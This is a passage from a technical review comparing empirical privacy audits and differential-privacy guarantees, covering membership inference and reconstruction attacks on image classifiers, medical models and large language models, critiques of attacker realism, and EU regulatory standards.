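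Errors by the tester can also cause false alarms. Dorseuil and colleagues estimate that choosing the best threshold without correction could lead a tester to reject a correct program in up to one in five audits. A regulator who relied on such audits would need to require that the tester choose a valid method before seeing the scores.

Even a correct alarm does not show where the error is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that checks the program's internal steps. The test runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and replaces the new outputs of those steps with the recorded ones. Everything calculated from those outputs should now be identical in both runs, so any difference means that private data has reached a part of the program that should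 not depend on it. The test also measures how much the input to each noisy step changed between runs and compares this with the program's declared maximum.

The clinic that based its noise level on the largest value in its data would fail this test, because removing the patient with a value of 100 would change that level. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, which developers use for DP-SGD, and found 13 violations of the stated guarantees. Their basic test does not require many runs, so a developer can repeat it whenever the code changes. It can find only errors that appear on the datasets tried, so passing it does not prove a program is correct.

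### What would settle the size of the gap

Few questions remain about the proof for an attacker who can see every training step and insert gradients, so audits that use this attacker are now most useful for finding faulty code.

The audits suggest that hiding all but the final model gives little worst-case protection against an attacker who can plant gradients or choose the initial parameters. A tester could check this without assuming a Gaussian curve by training a very small model millions of times, enough to measure the rare outcomes that determine ε. If the resulting lower bound on ε also came close to the proven value, theorists could improve the guarantee only by adding assumptions, such as random initial parameters.

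How far the formal bound overstates leakage is least certain for an attacker who plants ordinary records in the training data of a model with random initial parameters and sees only the trained model. A stronger audit could show that the existing bound is nearly right, and a new proof for this attacker could show that it is too high, but failed audits alone cannot show which is true. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that finding the exact ε of an arbitrary algorithm is computationally intractable. Modi and colleagues hope that repeated failures to detect leakage from a method will lead theorists to try to prove that it leaks less.

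For filtered training, a tester could start with the real records that the filter came closest to removing. Training many models with and without each of these records would show whether the filter has reduced the highest leakage or moved it to another person's record.

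## Whether real attackers are weaker than tests and proofs assume

Some researchers argue that attack tests and formal proofs both exaggerate the danger to real people. A typical attack test gives the attacker data similar to the training set, time to train hundreds of models, and a list of candidates, half of whom are in the training set. The proof for DP-SGD goes further and allows for an attacker who knows every record except one. A neighbour or an insurer is unlikely to have such advantages, so developers may be giving up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody could carry out.

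In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) directed this argument at the European Union. According to the paper, EU rules treat releasing a trained model as about as risky as releasing the data itself, and so hold back European AI companies for little benefit. In March 2026, Jebreel and colleagues, including Domingo-Ferrer, turned the argument into a checklist and applied it to the best-known attacks.

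### Five conditions for a genuine threat

Jebreel and colleagues hold that a membership inference attack threatens privacy only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. **Sensitive disclosure.** The training data covers a whole population, all the records that match what the attacker knows have the same confidential value, and the attacker could plausibly know that much.
2. **No overfitting.** The model's accuracy on its training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
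3. **A competitive model.** The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
4. **Reliability.** The attack finds some members at a false positive rate near zero, and its precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member.
5. **Affordability.** The attacker needs at most one extra model, a fairly simple decision rule and a limited number of queries.

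They examined 13 attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, in 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset. Only 37 pairings came with enough information to judge overfitting, and 10 of those passed the overfitting check. Of the 50 pairings with a known test accuracy, 12 used a competitive model. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61 pairings, and 8 of the 13 attacks needed too many resources. No attack met conditions 2 to 5 together. The two that came closest were both tested on MNIST, but one needed 50 extra models and the other was unreliable.

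These counts describe how researchers set up their experiments, so they are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could do. An attack reported without the model's accuracy might still work on a better model. The missing accuracy figures matter most for the Texas hospital discharge records, one of the few medical datasets in the review. LiRA identified 33.2% of members there at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 97% when one candidate in ten is a member. That meets the review's standard for reliability, but the review gives no accuracy figures for the model, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model was overfitted or competitive.

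The cut-offs also exclude some models that leak a great deal. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a competitive model needs about 94.5%. Aerni and colleagues tested an undefended model with 94.5% accuracy, right at the cut-off. Its overfitting gap was at most 5.5 points, because training accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Their attack found all the canaries in its training data.

### LiRA against better-trained models

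The same group ran its own experiments in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, training 256 models for each setup and using each in turn as the target. The first CIFAR-10 setup copied the original LiRA tests. The second added common measures against overfitting, such as altering the training images more heavily and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The third also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

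The researchers also made the attacker choose a threshold using only the reference models. The precision columns below use thresholds intended to give a false positive rate of 0.001%.

| CIFAR-10 setup | Test loss divided by training loss | Accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
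| Less overfitting | 1.9 | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 1.4 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Better training made the models more accurate and harder to attack, so developers have good reason to adopt it. On CIFAR-100, the same changes with pretraining raised accuracy from 69.3% to 83.6% and cut the attack's true positive rate from 15.8% to 2.4%.

Precision fell partly because thresholds did not transfer well from the reference models to the target. In the second setup, the actual false positive rate averaged 0.033%, more than 30 times the intended rate. It varied widely between targets, so a few bad thresholds probably caused most of the errors. A simpler version of LiRA, which uses the same standard deviations for every record, had a false positive rate of only 0.002%. Its precision was 96.7% when one candidate in ten was a member, although it found only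 0.6% of members. This attack passes the review's tests for overfitting and reliability. The model misses the accuracy cut-off by just 0.4 points, so the only clear failure is on cost.

The attack also flagged different images when the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. Across 12 repeats of the second setup, it flagged 4,833 images at least once, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in every repeat. Rankings were steadier, and on average 330 of the 500 most exposed images in one repeat were also among the 500 most exposed in another. The researchers therefore recommend LiRA for ranking records by risk, but advise against relying on a single run to identify the few that need protection.

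They add that this instability does not make any particular model safe. A hospital releases one model, and if that model has memorised a patient's record, an attacker can exploit that even if another training run would have exposed a different patient.

More seriously, the true positive rates and precision figures are averages over ordinary images. RelaxLoss, which also curbs overconfidence on training data, looked safe by such averages but exposed most canaries. Knolle and colleagues found near-perfect attacks on some patients despite precautions against overfitting. Careful training clearly protects typical records, but these experiments don't show how well it protects the most exposed ones.

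### How rare members make accusations unreliable

The table shows how precision falls as members become rarer. It uses the pooled true positive rate of 4% and the most exposed image's rate of 99.9% from the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20,000 models, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of candidates who are members | Precision at the pooled rate | Precision for the most exposed image |
|---|---|---|
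| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 29% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 50% |

Most published tests assume the first row. Jebreel and colleagues are right that this assumption makes attacks look more dangerous than they would be if someone checked a whole town. But the second column describes attacks on an average person, and an attack on the most exposed person remains fairly reliable until members are very rare.

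To reach 95% precision when a proportion p of candidates are members, an attack needs

TPR / FPR ≥ 19 × (1 − p) / p.

The required ratio is 171 when p is 10% and 1,881 when p is 1%. The pooled CIFAR-10 attack has a ratio of 40, which is too low in both cases. The attack on the most exposed image has a ratio of 999, which is high enough when p is 10% but not when p is 1%.

The same calculation gives the guarantee that would satisfy someone who accepts this standard. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits the ratio to e^ε. If one candidate in ten is a member, no attack can reach 95% precision when ε is below ln 171, or about 5.1. If one in a hundred is a member, the threshold is about 7.5. The base-rate argument therefore supports a looser guarantee than the ε ≤ 1 favoured in NIST's draft, but there is still a case for having a guarantee.

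The right value of p, the probability before the attack that a person is in the training data, depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a hospital in a city of one million trains a model on 10,000 of the 20,000 people it has screened. Then p is 1% for a random resident, but 50% for someone the attacker saw entering the screening clinic. A developer who publishes the hospital's name and the scan dates makes it easier to narrow the list of candidates. Low base rates give more protection when the dataset contains only people with a particular disease, because most evidence that would raise p already suggests that the person has the disease.

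A 95% standard also assumes that the attacker needs near certainty. An attack that raises the probability of membership from 1% to 29% would not convince a court, and the person could plausibly deny taking part. But an insurer that can quietly turn down applicants may not need to convince anyone. In both papers, the Jebreel group accepts that uncertain results can still give an attacker leads to investigate, so it disagrees with its critics mainly about how much such leads matter.

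### The membership paradox

The first condition rests on an argument that Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. Domingo-Ferrer illustrates it with Alice, who wants to know whether a model was trained on data about her neighbour Neil. She knows details such as his age, job and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. If the data is a sample of the population, the record may belong to someone else with the same details, and Neil can deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in it. She could then learn his income only if everyone who matches his details earns about the same.

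This reasoning works for a table of ages, jobs and postcodes, but not when the record itself identifies a person, as a genome or a chest X-ray usually does. If Alice has Neil's X-ray and an attack indicates that it was in the training data, Neil can deny this only by arguing that the attack was wrong, because no other patient has the same image. The review recommends training on a smaller sample as a safeguard. This would make Neil less likely to be in the data, but if he were, he still could not claim that the X-ray was someone else's.

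The other half of the paradox depends on which population the dataset covers. A registry of every HIV patient in a city is complete, but outsiders do not know who is in it, and learning that Neil is in it reveals his diagnosis. Learning that someone is in an incomplete registry also reveals their diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer and the later review both acknowledge that membership in such a dataset reveals the disease. Yet under a literal reading of the first condition, an attack on any incomplete disease registry would not count, however accurate it was.

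Pooled DNA data had this structure, and the US National Institutes of Health closed public access to it after Homer and colleagues published their attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) also treats membership inference as a serious threat in medicine, because the training data typically contains sensitive patient records.

The paradox is more persuasive for data about the general population. Someone who already has a complete record usually gains little by learning that a model trained on it. But an attacker who lacks one field could try every possible value. Domingo-Ferrer describes testing a person's record with "AIDS" as the diagnosis, then "cancer", and so on, to see which version the model trained on. This works only if the attack can distinguish between nearly identical records, and the review cites evidence that attacks often mistake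 similar non-members for members.

### Whether attacks cost too much

Jebreel and colleagues consider an attack disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target model. By that rule, any attack that trains two or more extra models is disproportionate. The rule makes sense for a model that took months to train, but many medical models are small. Their own 256 CIFAR-10 models took about 29 hours to train, at roughly seven minutes each. An insurer could afford that, and could reuse the same reference models for every person it wants to check.

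The review also classes RMIA as resource-intensive, partly because the attacker has to query the target model about many population records. The attacker can make those queries once and reuse the answers for every record being tested. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models without training a model themselves, using an existing one as the reference.

The review's ratings describe attacks published up to 2024. Newer attacks such as IMIA also need less computation, so the ratings could become outdated while the models they cover are still in use.

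### Why a large ε may still protect

The argument that real attackers are weaker than assumed also applies to proofs. At ε = 7 with δ = 0, differential privacy allows an attacker to be right up to 99.9% of the time when half the candidates are members, yet companies deploy systems with ε at or above 7, and known attacks on them often fail. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers the explanation that a practical attacker does not know who else is in the data, and that the data is usually easier to protect than the worst possible dataset.

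They define practical membership privacy for an attacker who knows a pool of 2n people and knows that a random half of them are in the dataset. The definition resembles differential privacy, but it averages over all the ways of choosing the other members. Every ε-differentially private method satisfies it with the same ε or a smaller one. If the new parameter is ε̃, no such attacker can be right about anyone with probability above

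1 / (1 + e^(−ε̃)).

Lowy and colleagues calculated ε̃ for simple mechanisms on simulated data. One mechanism chose an approximate centre for six one-dimensional records. Its ε was about 28.5, which guarantees almost nothing, but its ε̃ was 2.14. In another test, they multiplied two of the records in the pool by 100 to make extreme outliers. With an ε of 10, ε̃ was 0.123, so the practical attacker could be right at most 53% of the time. The outliers hide everyone else's contribution from this attacker, who, unlike a worst-case attacker, doesn't know whether each outlier is present and so can't subtract its effect.

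The first result offers limited reassurance, because an ε̃ of 2.14 still allows 89% attack accuracy. The datasets were also tiny, because the calculation takes exponentially longer as records are added. For averages with normally distributed noise, the researchers could handle 100 records, and an ε of more than 10 fell to an ε̃ below 0.9. But they set δ to 0.01, which for 100 records is high enough to permit publishing one randomly chosen member's full record.

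Practical membership privacy also lacks differential privacy's composition rule for repeated releases, and Lowy and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement. Their results show how attacks can be weak even when ε is large, but they include no figure that a developer could rely on for a neural network.

Tests on real networks give mixed evidence on whether a large ε helps in practice. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD with a huge ε usually leaked less than empirical defences. But *Stolen Memories* (2019), which attacked models using their internal parameters, concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". An attack test can show that a particular large ε helped against a known attack, but it cannot guarantee that the same ε will protect against other attacks.

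### Limits on reconstruction

A stronger argument for a large ε applies when the attacker wants to recover a record's contents. In a social network, for example, membership is usually public and the secret is a private photo or message. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) studies an attacker who knows every other training record and has some idea of what the missing one looks like.

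Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the record closely enough without seeing the model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes proved in 2022 that if DP-SGD uses the whole dataset at each of T steps, with noise multiplier σ, the chance of success is at most

exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/(2σ²)))²),

provided that the first square root is larger than the second. Otherwise the formula gives no protection.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved a simpler and tighter limit from the trade-off curve. An attacker whose best blind guess succeeds with probability κ cannot do better, after seeing the model, than the highest true positive rate that the curve allows at a false positive rate of κ. The same limit covers reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out one person in the data. For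 Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

The table compares the two limits for μ = 1, which corresponds to ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001.

| Chance of guessing the record without the model | Limit from the 2022 formula | Limit from the trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012% | 0.009% |

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker must choose among many possible records instead of two answers. At μ = 5, or an ε of about 33, an attacker could be right about membership 99.4% of the time when half the candidates are members. But if the chance of blindly guessing a photograph is one in a trillion, the chance of reconstructing it at the same μ is at most 2.1%.

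That protection disappears if the attacker has a short list. With ten equally likely candidates for the missing photograph, the limit at μ = 5 is 99.99%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that developers could make a release look safe by assuming an attacker who knows too little. For models released to the public, they suggest reporting the largest gain over blind guessing across all values of κ.

The state-level data from the 2020 US census were released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By a standard calculation, the release could improve an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier method based on Rényi differential privacy gives 73 points, and their method gives 52. In a language task with the gain limited to 15 points, their method required less noise than the earlier one, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Much of the apparent danger of a large ε therefore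 comes from loose conversions of ε into attack risk, which can be corrected without assuming a weak attacker.

Another of their census figures shows why the choice of baseline matters. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they report a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points. Someone who guesses that everyone is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attacker could gain more than 0.01 percentage points, even from the raw data. People who have the disease can learn very little about their own risk from this figure.

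Hayes and colleagues also tested actual attacks. When the attacker saw only the final model, reconstruction failed at every reasonable privacy setting. When the attacker saw the noisy gradients from every step, reconstruction began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They found that two DP-SGD runs with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in reconstruction risk. Developers who want to defend against reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk directly from the trade-off curve.

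*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) bounds the attacker's error rather than the chance of success. It extends Fisher information loss to private gradient descent, but acknowledges that its main bounds do not fully cover the outside knowledge real attackers use, such as the smoothness of natural images.

### Very loose guarantees for medical images

In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues tested how much privacy hospitals could give up while still preventing the reconstruction of patients' images. They considered federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server. In their realistic scenario, the server is malicious and chooses a network design that lets it calculate the images from the gradients. They counted an image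 as reconstructed if it was more than 80% similar to the original on a standard scale.

The model scores below measure how well predictions match the true labels or, for the liver scans, how well the predicted tumour outlines match the real ones. A perfect score is 100%.

| Dataset | ε | Model score | Proven worst-case limit on reconstruction | Images reconstructed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
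| 1.3 million scans of several kinds | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,015 skin photographs | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 131 liver scans, tumour outlines | 8 | 3.0% | 18% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 8, the tumour model is useless and the skin model is much worse than it would be without privacy. At ε = 10⁹, neither model loses measurable accuracy, and the attack still fails. There is therefore little reason to leave out this tiny amount of noise, and Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data with no differential privacy at all is negligent. Jebreel and colleagues also start from the premise that the standard attacker is unrealistic, but their recommendation is nearly the opposite.

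The last column is the weak point. An attack that calculates images directly from exact gradients is easy to disrupt with noise, so its failure is weaker evidence that an attacker who expects the noise would also fail. The CIFAR-10 attack by Hayes and colleagues worked at values of ε far below 10⁹, although their attacker also knew every other training record. Even the original attack succeeded on some liver scans once ε reached 10¹⁵. Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to the proven limits, which are 100% at these settings. They also accept that such a large ε does not protect against membership inference, and that the figures overstate the protection for patients with several images.

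A hospital with no better option should still add the noise, but it should describe the result as a defence against one known attack. Calling the model "differentially private" would suggest far more protection than ε = 10⁹ provides.

### What European law counts as a realistic attacker

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data as anonymous if nobody can identify a person by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Jebreel and colleagues cite this test in support of their condition on affordability.

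The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or obtain it through queries. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

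This goes against the claim that European rules treat every trained model like a release of its data. A developer can argue that an attack is too expensive or needs information nobody has. But "insignificant" is a demanding standard, and the Opinion lists resistance to membership inference among the evidence regulators may consider. It also distinguishes models anyone can use from those open only to a company's employees, since the public may include attackers with unknown skills and methods. It sets no maximum for ε or for an attack's true positive rate, so it does not settle whether raising the probability of membership from 1% to 29% is acceptable.

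The GDPR's test also takes account of technological developments, which matters because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its parameters. A hospital that finds a leak in an online prediction service can shut the service down. If it has published the model, anyone with a copy can try new attacks for years, and a diagnosis may remain sensitive for the rest of the patient's life. Testing with attacks that are practical today therefore gives reasonable evidence of the privacy risk from a service the hospital controls, but much weaker evidence of the risk from a published model.

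### Testing attackers with realistic knowledge

The most useful experiment would combine both sides' methods. Researchers would train accurate, well-regularised models on hospital data, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* did on public images, and have the attacker choose thresholds using only reference models. They would then calculate precision for each patient, assuming that 10%, 1% or 0.1% of candidates are members. The sceptics would be right about that kind of model if precision stayed low even for the most exposed patients, but good training would not be enough to protect any patients for whom precision stayed above 95% when 1% of candidates are members.

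Such a study would still have to assume what attackers know. A hospital could test that assumption by hiring outsiders to attack a model through its public interface, with a fixed budget and only public information about the patients, who would have to consent. The results would show how far an attacker can narrow the list of candidates, and so which value of p is realistic. Researchers now mostly assume a value of p, and the choice can change the precision of the same attack from 98% to 4%.

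Researchers need to test reconstruction attacks that can cope with DP-SGD's noise on medical images at large values of ε, between 8 and 10⁹. A successful attack would show where the practical protection ends. Repeated failures would be encouraging, but a hospital could rely on them fully only if someone proved a limit on how well an attacker could reconstruct a patient's data without knowing the other patients' records.

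## Whether either measure works for large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that researchers can train hundreds of times on data they know. A large language model costs too much to retrain for a test, its developer usually keeps the training data secret, and facts about one person may appear in many documents. These obstacles affect both attack tests and formal guarantees.

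LiRA requires dozens or hundreds of reference models, and few testers can afford to train even one language model as large as the target. Formal guarantees are also expensive, because a developer cannot add one to a finished model and must train with DP-SGD from the start.

When training data is secret, it is hard for outsiders to run a fair membership inference test, because they have no reliable sample of members or of non-members from the same population. They can read a published ε without seeing the data, but how much protection it gives a particular person depends on how many of the protected units contain that person's information, which only the developer can count.

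Repetition makes membership unclear. Suppose a developer leaves out a news article about a patient but trains on ten others that quote it. The article is a non-member, yet the model may have learned everything in it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also describes the opposite case, in which a paraphrase of a training text keeps the sensitive information but no longer matches the original. Repetition also weakens formal guarantees, because a guarantee for one text gives less protection to a fact that appears in several.

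### Early attacks on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code with a separate test set, so the researchers could draw non-members from the same sources as members. None of the attacks required training new models. The most successful one compared the target model's loss on a text with that of another existing language model. Against the largest Pythia model, its AUC was 0.56 across the whole Pile. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the highest AUC was 0.72.

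One reason is that developers usually train a language model on each text only about once. Duan and colleagues found that attacks worked better as the number of passes increased, using a different set of models that had been trained on the same data more than once. Another possible reason is overlap between members and non-members. In the average Wikipedia passage from the test set, 32.5% of the seven-word strings also appeared in the training data. But the figure was 76.9% for GitHub, where attacks worked best, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

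The researchers also changed a few tokens in texts from the models' training data. The attacks classified these edited texts as non-members, often with higher confidence than they did genuine non-members. A lightly edited letter could still reveal a patient's diagnosis, so a test of exact membership can miss the leakage that matters to the patient.

### Tests that detected dates instead of leakage

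Other papers reported attacks on language models with AUCs of about 0.8. The researchers usually had no matching test set, so they collected members from sources the model had probably trained on and used similar texts, often from a later period, as non-members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that tests of membership inference attacks may not measure leakage at all. They built "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and never query the model. On eight published test datasets, these classifiers beat the best reported attack.

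| Test dataset | Measure | Best reported attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
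| LAION-MI, images with captions | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg books | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues labelled a text a member if it mentioned no date after 2022. This rule found 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did, and their classifier based on the words in each text found 94.7%.

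Narrowing the time gap did not fully solve the problem. One dataset compares research papers posted on arXiv in February 2023 with those posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

Most of the blind classifiers had the advantage of learning from labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker may not have, and on three datasets they outperformed the attacks by less than one percentage point. But even if they had only matched the attacks, the attacks' success could still come entirely from differences between the texts. The models may still leak, but these datasets cannot show whether they do. Das and colleagues recommend testing models whose training and test data come from a random split, such as those trained on the Pile.

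### Attacks with thousands of reference models

The low scores on the Pile could mean that language models leak little, or that attacks without specially trained reference models are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA at a much greater scale. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text from the public dataset C4. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool, which ruled out differences in date or source between the training text and the held-out text.

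The table shows results with 128 reference models per attack. The target models trained for one pass over their data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computation efficiently.

| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

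The attack clearly beat guessing against most of these models, but its AUC never reached 0.7. For the 140-million-parameter model, doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so a larger version of the same attack would probably not raise it much further. The scores may be slightly too high, because training sets drawn from a fixed pool vary too little, as Jälkö and colleagues showed.

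Model size had no consistent effect in this test. But when Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting leakage from much larger commercial models.

Repeating the data also increased leakage. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.57 to 0.80. Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used earlier, and the most exposed texts tended to be long.

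A few exposed texts can have little effect on an AUC, so the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members are more informative. For one model, 713 of them were members, in a test where half of all candidates were. If only one in ten candidates had been members, about 22% of these classifications would have been correct, compared with 82% for the pooled attack on CIFAR-10 images. However, LiRA fitted each curve to only about 64 scores, and there were millions of candidates. Some of the highest scores may come from badly fitted curves, which could hide a small number of texts that an attacker could identify almost every time.

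Researchers are also improving attacks that need no reference models. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes one, CAMIA, which is designed for models that generate text, and reports that it nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier methods. If those methods detected only a small share of members, CAMIA could still miss most of them.

An attacker can do much better by combining many texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents. Suppose an attack on one blog post has an AUC of 0.55, and the scores for posts in and out of the training data are normally distributed with equal spread. If the attacker adds up the scores for 100 posts by the same author, all of them in the training data or all left out, and the errors are independent, the AUC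 rises to 0.90. An attacker could therefore infer that a prolific author's posts were used for training, even without being able to tell reliably for any single post.

### What an extraction rate measures

Developers of language models often report an extraction rate instead. The tester takes a sample of training texts, gives the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compares its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. The extraction rate is the share of texts for which the two match exactly. Some tests also count texts for which no more than 10% of the continuation differs.

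The extraction rate can be measured without reference models or matching non-members, and it detects an obvious harm. But a low rate does not show that membership leakage is low. Suppose training on a text raises the probability that the model will produce its next 50 tokens from one in 10⁴⁰ to one in 10³⁵. If that probability varied much less among models that never trained on the text, an attacker could detect the 100,000-fold increase, even though nobody would ever see the model produce those tokens.

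Hayes and colleagues found such a difference in practice. They could not extract any of the 713 correctly identified members with a realistic number of attempts. If a model produces the right continuation with probability q, an attacker who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The easiest member to extract had a q of about one in 100,000, so a 90% chance of extracting it would take about 230,000 attempts.

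Extraction rates can also be too high, because a model may correctly complete a predictable text that it never trained on. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the success rate on similar texts that they kept out of training.

### Planted canaries in fine-tuned models

A one-run audit avoids the problem of finding matching non-members, because the canaries that the tester leaves out serve as controls. Developers have often used random tokens as canaries and found little memorisation. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests understate leakage because models learn some kinds of unusual text more easily than others.

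Researchers fine-tuned ten open models and planted canaries that each consisted of an ordinary prompt followed by a one-token secret. In one design, the secret was a token that appeared nowhere else in the training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, a simple loss threshold detected 49.6% of these canaries at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% of canaries with random secrets. The detection rate may be higher for canaries that the model actually saw. Each canary had a 1% chance of selection at each of 100 steps, so if the selections were independent, about 37% never entered training.

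The same attack was much weaker when the model was trained to predict every token, as in pretraining, instead of only the secret. The true positive rate for the new-token canaries fell to 13.2%. A successful audit of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how much a model leaks from its original training data.

Panda and colleagues also audited models they had fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 4. They obtained lower bounds on ε of about 1 from a single training run, without access to the model's parameters. Part of the gap is statistical, because even a perfect attack with 100 correct guesses would certify an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. The audit detected no leakage when the model saw each canary about once or when it learned to predict every token, both of which are normal in pretraining.

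A token that never occurs elsewhere is also unlike most personal data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use a language model to write canaries in the style of the private data, with a setting that makes it choose less likely words. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries and kept another 3,000 as controls. The attack score for a text c is

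log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | original model),

so the original model serves as a reference and nobody has to train another one. Mitchell and colleagues report that their canaries gave much stronger signals than earlier designs when they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory.

They recommend planting canaries in the same training run that produces the released model. A developer can inspect these canaries freely because they contain no private data, and can repeat them to measure how well a secret shared by several records is protected. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses a similar design for contact details. It plants 800 email addresses and phone numbers at six levels of repetition and keeps 1,000 others as controls.

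Some companies release only synthetic text from a fine-tuned model, hoping to protect the original records. Mitchell and colleagues audit such a release by training a second model on the synthetic text and checking whether it assigns higher probabilities to the planted canaries than to the controls. This test detected more leakage than earlier ones, which looked for synthetic texts that resembled a canary.

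*Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes testing already trained models with random strings that occur naturally in their training data, such as cryptographic hashes and the keys people use to log in to servers. A tester can generate unlimited new strings of the same kind to serve as non-members, which avoids the problem with dates. The tester must still know which strings the model trained on. A hash may also be easier or harder for a model to memorise than a patient's name, so the result may not apply to ordinary text.

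### VaultGemma's guarantee and memorisation tests

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and called it the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

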